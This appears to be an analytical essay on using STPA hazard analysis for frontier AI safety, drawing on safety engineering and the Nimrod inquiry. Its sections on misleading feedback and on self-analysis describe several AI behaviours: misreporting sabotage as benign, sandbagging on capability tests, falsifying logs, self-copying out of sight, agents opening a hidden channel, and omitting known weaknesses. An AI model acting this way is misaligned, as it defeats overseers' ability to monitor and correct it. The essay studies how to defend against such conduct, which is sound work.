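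Even in better-understood areas, nobody can check a model of catastrophic AI risk against actual events, the way insurers check flood models against flood records. Jackson and colleagues add that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some possible scenarios. A lower bound can help a company choose between safeguards, but it can't show that an AI model is safe enough to release. An STPA can't show that either, so choosing it over a weak quantitative risk model doesn't solve this problem.

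### Ranking hazards without probabilities

Carlucci and colleagues left ranking to developers, so a developer that has finished an STPA still needs a way to decide what to fix first.

Analysts record which hazards each unsafe control action could lead to, which gives one clue about which actions to address first. In Mylius's example, a delay in shutting down the agent after an attempted theft could lead to 12 of the 18 hazards, and an auditor's misplaced trust in malicious work could lead to ten, so the company might start with the delay. But these counts depend on how finely the analysts divided the hazards, and one catastrophic hazard may matter more than a dozen mild ones.

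Another option is semi-quantitative estimation, which Touzet and colleagues describe as giving numerical values to judgements that would otherwise be verbal. A team might score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This is quick but can mislead, because a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) would score the same as a frequent nuisance (5 × 1). The company should therefore look at the most severe losses separately.

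Rankings can also be more reliable than the numbers behind them. Suppose one risk model estimates that faster shutdown would prevent $80 million of damage a year, better monitoring $40 million and extra code review $10 million. Another estimates $8 million, $5 million and $1 million. The estimates differ by a factor of eight to ten, but faster shutdown comes first in both. Jackson and colleagues consider this kind of agreement a good sign, and think it may matter more for decisions than accurate totals.

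Analysts can also combine the two approaches. An STPA could supply scenarios that a quantitative model has left out, and analysts could then estimate probabilities wherever they have data. For example, a company can measure how often its duty engineer misses a practice alert, even if it can't measure how often a model will try to steal code. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar division of work between risk modelling and safety cases, which can use the modelling results to support their arguments.

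### When the feedback misleads

FRAM assumes that work varies because people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that an agent deliberately adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring would break this assumption. Barrett and colleagues say their STPA-based framework does not attempt to address alignment, although their prompts include the case of an AI that obeys commands only when they suit its goals.

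Deception is not entirely new to safety engineers, since people can deceive their managers. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which a chief executive directs thousands of people who together know far more than any one person. They also warn that an AI might deceive people much faster and on a much larger scale than an employee could.

STPA's control loops all depend on feedback, and a strategic model could influence what its controllers see. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models can suspect they are being tested, and that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Models can also misdescribe their work. In an earlier study, the AI Security Institute gave models a history in which they had already reasoned about sabotage. When Anthropic's Claude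 Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, although its reasoning showed otherwise. Two other Claude models did this in 5–8% of cases. A monitor that read only the model's explanations could have missed these cases.

A controller cannot distinguish between situations that give it the same feedback. A model that fails a hacking test may be unable to hack, or it may have failed on purpose. If the release committee sees the same result either way, no decision rule will let it approve the weak model and hold back the strong one. The company can then look for feedback that would differ between the two cases, such as a reading of the model's internal activity, or choose safeguards that would work in both, such as keeping the model off the internet.

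STPA can help here if analysts ask, for each item of feedback, who or what could falsify it and what the controller would see if that happened. They can do this without knowing whether the model is deceptive. But they may not think of every method a capable model could use, and the analysis will omit any they miss.

*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay named after a book by Leveson, extends the problem to the people and institutions above the model. Its author modelled loss-of-control risks at the UK institute in 2024. The essay argues that an AI could act on any level of the hierarchy meant to control it. For example, it could falsify logs, copy itself somewhere nobody monitors, or help to weaken regulation through lobbying. Even if the AI deceives nobody, a company that automates its research will have fewer employees who might notice and report a problem.

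Some future systems may be impossible to control. Barrett and colleagues suggest that an analysis could still be useful in that case if it showed the designers that they should not build the system. This would be hard to show in practice, because analysts who can't find an adequate control may not know whether none exists or they just haven't thought of it yet. A company that wants to go ahead will probably prefer the second explanation.

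### Keeping up with new models

Google's STPA pilot took five months. An AI company that replaced its coding model every two months would replace it twice during an analysis of that length.

A new model doesn't make the whole analysis out of date. The entries most at risk are those that depend on what the model can do and how quickly it can do it. Others, such as the name of the person who may halt a session at night, have nothing to do with the model's abilities.

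For risk models, participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop proposed recording every assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence. They generally agreed that a significant change, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result, should trigger an update. If a company relied only on fixed dates, it might update too late when things were changing fast and waste effort when they weren't. The hypothetical company with the new coding model could use a list like this:

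| Assumption | What could make it false | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the code takes at least four hours | A faster model, or access to the internet | The time limits for detecting a problem, deciding and withdrawing access |
| The monitor detects attempts to reach other systems | A new model, or a higher alert threshold | The trial attacks on the monitor |
| Agents can't communicate with one another | A server or folder that several agents share | The control diagram, and the four questions for each new command |
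| The duty engineer can check a serious alert within 30 minutes | More alerts, or fewer staff | The practice alerts |

The list helps only with assumptions that someone has written down. At OpenAI, agents turned a server for software packages into a message board, which shows why the list should include assumptions that seem too obvious to mention.

A quantitative model can be easier to update. In Murray and colleagues' models, analysts enter an AI system's results on two tests of hacking ability, and the estimated risk changes accordingly. But once a system can do every task in both tests, its results can't improve, so more capable systems would get the same estimate. The models also leave out most of the ways defenders might respond. With either approach, analysts still need to re-examine how people use each new system.

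At the hypothetical company, permission to use a model already lapses when the version changes. The company could also require analysts to redo the affected entries before permission returns. An outdated analysis would then delay the new model instead of leaving staff to use it with the wrong safeguards. AI systems could speed up the revision, as Mylius suggests, but people would need to check the AI's work carefully. Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity when AI systems help to estimate the risks of systems like themselves.

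### Whose losses count?

An STPA can't guarantee that its diagram and list of losses are complete, and Barrett and colleagues know of no hazard analysis method that can. Ziosi and colleagues point out that decisions about scope at the start also determine which impacts get most attention and which stakeholders have a say.

A narrow analysis of frontier AI could leave out many losses. All six losses in Mylius's example fall on the AI company, although Mylius says a full analysis might include losses to others, such as harm to national security. Carlucci and colleagues also considered only the developer's losses, but they acknowledge that what the company counts as stolen property could, for society, mean the uncontrolled spread of a dangerous technology.

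Harms spread thinly across many people are especially easy to leave out of a hazard analysis. Suppose 20 million voters ask a chatbot about an election, and its answers mislead one in 1,000 of them into changing their vote. That would be 20,000 votes, enough to decide a close election. But no single conversation would look very dangerous, and the company might never learn how many votes had changed.

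Maynard calls risks that companies neglect "orphan risks". Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard identifies four filters that affect whether a risk stays in a company's own framework: whether the company can measure it, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much managing it would harm the company's competitive position.

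OpenAI, for example, tracked persuasion in its first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and model autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion because it did not fit a framework for preventing specific severe harms, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026, it included much the same risk, now called "harmful manipulation", in the governance framework it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and Europe.

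Maynard sees little evidence that the danger suddenly increased, and attributes the change to the new rules. That seems plausible, since the EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a risk developers must consider. OpenAI's earlier decision may still have been reasonable, because thresholds don't work well for a risk that nobody can measure. The company says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory.

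STPA doesn't require a risk to be measurable or to cause a minimum number of deaths, so analysts could list voter manipulation as a loss in step one. But if the company alone decides who the stakeholders are, Maynard's filters could remove the risk before the analysis begins. The analysts might then examine every command carefully without asking how the chatbot affects elections. Inviting outsiders, such as election officials, to help choose the losses would make this less likely.

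Analysts could also draw a wider boundary. *Engineering a Safer World* recommends including company boards, regulators, courts and public debate. Carlucci and colleagues feared that mixing these levels would make the analysis vague, but two linked analyses could avoid this. One would treat the company as the controller of its models, and the other as controlled by regulators and courts. In the election example, analysts working on society as a whole would ask who could order the company to correct misleading answers, and how that person would learn about them. The company's own analysis could then include a requirement to check a sample of the chatbot's election answers and report the results.

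Some harms may have no controller. Barrett and colleagues mention the concern that people could gradually lose power as society comes to depend on AI. Many companies could contribute to this even if none broke its own safety constraints. An analysis could show that a controller is missing, but people would still have to decide how much dependence is too much and who should have the authority to limit it.

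## Is it worth its cost, and should it be required?

An analysis that covers outsiders' losses and keeps up with new models takes a lot of staff time. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways a command can be unsafe and four types of loss scenario that each unsafe control action can have. A small system with 20 commands could therefore need 320 scenarios.

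20 × 4 × 4 = 320 loss scenarios

At 16 scenarios per command, 20 commands produce 320 scenarios. If an analyst took half an hour to write and check each one, the scenarios alone would take 160 hours, or four working weeks. On Raeisdanaei and colleagues' own figures, the number of scenarios grows in proportion to the number of commands, not exponentially as they say. Still, a frontier developer would have far more than 20 commands.

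Expertise is scarce too. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks. Thomas and Van Houdt estimate several years for the facilitator who leads a team. If both are right, a company could soon have trained analysts but nobody qualified to lead them.

The work could also delay decisions. If updating the analysis took a week for each new model, a company that released one every two months would lose up to six weeks a year, unless the analysts worked while other tests were running.

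The people who do hazard analysis could be working on security or alignment instead. AI as Normal Technology argues that extra investment now does more good in AI control than in alignment. Hazard analysis can show which controls are missing, so it competes less with control work than it might seem. But a company with a list of known security holes should probably fix those before it pays anyone to look for more.

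### How good are the replies about cost?

Mylius answers these objections in several ways, with varying support:

| Reply | What supports it |
|---|---|
| A company can start with its worst losses and benefit early | Google's pilot of STPA |
| Much of the analysis is reusable for other threats and products | No data yet. Mylius lists this as a question for research |
| Shared templates would reduce the cost for every developer | An analogy with AUTOSAR, a shared software framework for car electronics, whose users reported lower development costs |
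| Problems cost less to fix early | Studies of ordinary software defects |
| A control diagram makes later updates easier | Reasoning only |

The first reply has the best support, although the pilot was about keeping services running. The fourth applies only partly here, because redesigning software late is expensive, but changing who may halt a model is quick even after release. The organisational problems that STPA is supposed to be good at finding may therefore be cheap to fix late, and the main loss would be any harm that happened before the fix.

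Mylius also says that spending on prevention should be proportional to the possible harm. That justifies spending a lot to prevent a catastrophe, but it doesn't show that STPA is the best thing to spend it on.

### How a safety case turned into paperwork

Even a cheap analysis is a waste if nobody acts on it. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led the inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

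The aircraft had a safety case, as regulations required. Preparing it took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

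The executive summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how each of them failed:

- BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". At handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.
- The ministry's team put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and signed the work off. It later rated the fatal fire hazard "Tolerable".
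- QinetiQ also signed the work off, without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

The hot pipe was on the list of hazards as H73, but BAE Systems had left it open and unclassified. A better method of finding hazards would not have been enough, because the analysts had already found this one and then failed to assess it properly.

Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to read a long report closely. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted responsibility for failings in its own work and apologised.

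The problem went beyond one aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that military safety cases often gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Outside consultants wrote many of them without examining the equipment. Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that it had a safety case. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar complaints, including that auditors checked the paperwork but not what people were actually doing.

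Haddon-Cave warned that safety arguments drawn as diagrams of linked claims can make people overconfident because of their complexity. Some that he had seen were yards long. The warning applies to STPA because Mylius proposes turning its results into this kind of diagram. The links help only if somebody follows them and questions the claims. Mylius also cites the Nimrod Review, and takes from it that analysts should concentrate on findings that lead to action.

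Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when used properly and did not want to abolish them. The review recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority, according to Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* statement (2009).

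### What would stop this at an AI company?

An AI company's own analysts would know its systems better than outside consultants would. But a serious finding could delay a release that their managers want, and perhaps reduce the value of their own shares. Based on Haddon-Cave's recommendations, one way to handle this is to have insiders write the analysis and give people independent of the operation the power to reject it.

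The Nimrod failures suggest some specific precautions:

| What went wrong with the Nimrod | What an AI company could do |
|---|---|
| The ministry did not know how much work was unfinished | Put the number of unresolved entries, and the worst of them, on the first page |
| Reviewers signed reports they had not read | Plant a few serious errors in a draft and see whether the reviewers find them |
| Crews and maintenance staff took no part | Have duty engineers and monitoring staff check the control diagram |
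| People assumed the aircraft was safe | Give somebody the job of arguing that the model is not safe |
| Audits of safety cases looked at the process | Test the controls themselves, for instance with a practice alert on a Sunday night |

Bringing in an outsider is not enough. QinetiQ, for example, was supposed to be independent and signed anyway. Planting errors would therefore be a useful way to test outside auditors as well as the company's own reviewers. The company would also have to keep a public or confidential record of each time its leaders overruled a reviewer, so that a regulator could ask why.

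Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, emphasized above all a "questioning culture", in which people ask for proof and someone is willing to raise awkward questions. A company can't create that culture by having people fill in a form, but it can make awkward questions easier to ask, for example by having reviewers report to someone who isn't responsible for the release.

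### Can AI models do the analysis?

Much of the cost would disappear if AI models could do most of the work. Mylius thinks STPA suits such models because it divides the analysis into small questions whose linked answers people can check later. Carlucci and colleagues have already used a model to draft loss scenarios.

Early results were poor. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report that in two earlier studies, at most about half of a model's output was correct. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's results were unreliable unless people intervened.

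*Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) reports a University of York study in which ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and FRAM on their own. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and kept more closely to the requested format. But neither model applied systems thinking or followed up its own earlier answers. The second failure is serious when carrying out STPA, because each step depends on the one before.

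The models seem more useful as assistants. *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?* (Sujan, Slater and Crumpton) reports more encouraging exploratory results from questioning chatbots interactively about examples from healthcare and aviation. *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* (Seldon, 2025) compares models' safety documents with those of experienced engineers and also concludes that models should support rather than replace the engineers.

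Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the STPA handbook's diagram of an airliner's wheel brakes, along with lists of losses and hazards. They asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and people familiar with STPA graded the results:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

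The 98% score for loss scenarios is less impressive than it looks. The list of hazards included some from other examples in the handbook, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were about those hazards. One described a communication error that stops a satellite collecting scientific data, which has nothing to do with an airliner's brakes. The graders still marked all 22 as correct and useful. If those 22 are counted as incorrect, the score falls to 54% (27 of 50).

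GPT-4o may also have seen the handbook during training. The test measured how many of the model's answers were good, but not how many dangers the model missed. In a separate test, though, the model linked a hazard to a loss that the handbook's authors appear to have overlooked.

### Fixing the structure in advance

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, published in July, that is meant to prevent omissions. A model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates four blank entries for each command, and the model must either fill each one or explain why it doesn't apply. The software also checks for faults such as vague requirements and doubtful references to safety standards. It won't produce a report for distribution until an engineer has dealt with the errors or given a written reason for overriding them.

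The models varied in thoroughness despite the fixed structure. The team tested five models on a car's emergency brakes, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. The least thorough model averaged 45 entries per system, and the most thorough averaged 183.

This is probably because the model still draws the control structure. When the team had the tool analyse its own design, one model produced 48 entries and another 248. At four entries per command, their diagrams contained 12 and 62 commands. The software prompted the first model only about the 12 commands in its diagram, and the model answered every question. Some of the second model's extra commands may only have been finer divisions of the same ones.

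The tool can also make a failure look like a judgement. One model gave eight incomplete answers, and the software recorded them as "not applicable". The software's records show what happened, but a hurried reader might conclude that those commands were safe.

Detailed instructions reduced other errors. The team wrote 20 requests meant to tempt models into mistakes such as inventing a reference, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Giving the models 21 rules for doing the analysis raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference (1.05).

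In an earlier test, the tool seemed to recognise more of its own possible problems when it had the fullest set of rules, but the effect disappeared when the team repeated the test under fixed settings. Safety engineers have not yet scored the same analyses, so nobody knows how the tool compares with human experts.

The experiments cost only tens of dollars in model fees, so a company's main expense would be having people check the results. Today's best models are more capable than the ones in these studies and would probably make fewer errors. People should still check the control diagram first, because even a complete set of answers won't cover a command that the diagram leaves out.

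### When a model analyses its own safeguards

A frontier developer would probably want to use its best model for this work, and that model might be subject to the safeguards it was analysing. If it were scheming, it could leave out the weakness it planned to use, and it would learn about all the others.

Tetteh and colleagues' self-analysis gives only limited reassurance. They had worked out eight rules for governing tools like theirs, such as recording every request to a model. Given a description of the tool, two strong models together recovered all eight rules, while a weaker pair recovered three. Capable models can evidently find problems in a system they are part of, but these models had no obvious incentive to hide them.

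Random checks are good at finding common mistakes. If 5% of the entries are wrong, a reviewer who checks 60 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

But if a model has hidden one weakness among 600 entries, the same reviewer has a 10% chance of checking that entry (60 ÷ 600). If the model has left the weakness out, there is no entry to check.

The company could give the same task to models from different developers and investigate any differences between their answers. It could also plant known weaknesses in the description of the safeguards, although a model might recognise the test and report only the planted weaknesses. For the few safeguards that matter most, it would be safer for people to do the analysis themselves and keep the results where the company's agents can't read them.

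### Should governments require it?

Governments could rely on voluntary pilots, which Mylius recommends for companies that have no structured method. A pilot costs little and would provide real figures on costs and benefits. But the companies under the most pressure to release models might not run one, and a company has little reason to publish the results of a pilot that found serious weaknesses.

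An alternative is to require disclosure. Mylius wants developers to name or describe their method of hazard analysis in their safety frameworks. This would help outsiders judge the companies' claims and leave the choice of method to people who know the systems. But a company could truthfully write "we hold expert workshops" and change nothing. Disclosure would be more useful if an auditor could also see how many findings were still unresolved, which the Nimrod's reviewers needed to know.

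A stronger law would make developers analyse hazards systematically but let them choose how. The car industry's standard ISO 26262 is a model for this. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, it requires engineers to determine hazards systematically and names FMEA and HAZOP as suitable methods. Support for the general idea is fairly broad. Mylius cites a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues that recommends systematic risk modelling for frontier AI, and ISO's general guidance on risk also recommends a systematic approach. AI as Normal Technology recommends making standards for organisational governance a key way of restraining AI companies, and this duty could be part of such a standard. None of these sources proposes this exact law.

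Such a duty would apply to unwilling companies as well as careful ones, so a careful company would lose less by taking the time. It would also allow companies to use a better method than STPA. The main argument against it is that the Nimrod's safety case was a legal requirement too. Almost any process can be called systematic, and a regulator without the staff to read the analyses would mostly be collecting documents it couldn't check.

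The strictest option is to require companies to use a named method such as STPA. Auditors would then know what every analysis should contain and could compare companies easily. Even Mylius does not ask for this, and thinks it is too early to standardise how developers apply STPA. The closest thing to support comes from the FAA's project, where most of the specialists wanted STPA in safety assessments, but they were considering aircraft, not AI.

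The evidence that STPA beats other methods is too mixed to justify writing it into law. A legal requirement would make STPA hard to replace if something better appeared, and companies might neglect problems they would find with FRAM or a quantitative model. Haddon-Cave also warned of a "false comfort" in compliance, where people concentrate on the process and lose sight of the problem.

Disclosure seems justified already, since it would take a company only a few pages to write. Whether to require a systematic analysis depends more on the regulator. The requirement would be worthwhile if the regulator had staff who could find a hazard like H73 in a long document and the power to delay a release until somebody dealt with it.

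### How to run a fair pilot

Mylius proposes a pilot in which a company assigns one or two people to analyse a single threat it is concerned about. They learn STPA if they need to, interview staff who know the system, and then draw the control structure. Next, they list unsafe control actions and loss scenarios and compare them with the risks the company has already found. The company develops safeguards against anything new, and the analysts repeat the STPA to check whether the safeguards would work. Finally, the company weighs the staff time against the number and severity of the new scenarios.

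This would show whether STPA finds anything useful, but not whether it finds more than another method would. Any team that spends several months looking for problems will probably find some. If the STPA team finds 15 new scenarios and a second team holding ordinary expert workshops finds 12 in the same time, the advantage of STPA is three scenarios.

A fairer test would therefore need a comparison group with the same hours, the same access to staff and similar experience. Neither group should see the company's existing list of risks until it has finished. A third group could use an AI model to fill in the STPA entries, which would show how much time the model saves and what it misses.

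Before the teams start, the company should write down what counts as a serious finding and what result would persuade it to adopt or drop STPA. Otherwise it could choose whichever measure favoured the answer it wanted. Engineers should judge whether each finding is realistic without knowing which method produced it. They should also count false alarms, since ruling them out takes time.

The company could also test the teams on incidents it has never made public. It would give each team a description of the system as it stood before the incident and see which causes the team found. To be fair to every method, it should use all the serious incidents from a chosen period, not only those its usual process missed.

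The trial would need at least two teams per method, because a stronger team might do better whatever method it used. With three methods and two two-person teams for each, all working half-time for three months, the trial would take 18 person-months.

3 × 2 × 2 × ½ × 3 months = 18 person-months

Even six teams could reveal only large differences. Several developers could pool their results if they agreed on common terms and scoring. Mylius suggests that they do this with an independent organisation such as the Frontier Model Forum. They should also agree to publish the results whatever they are, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

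Six months later, the company should check how many of the serious findings it has fixed. The method that produced the shorter list may have improved safety more if the company acted on more of its findings.
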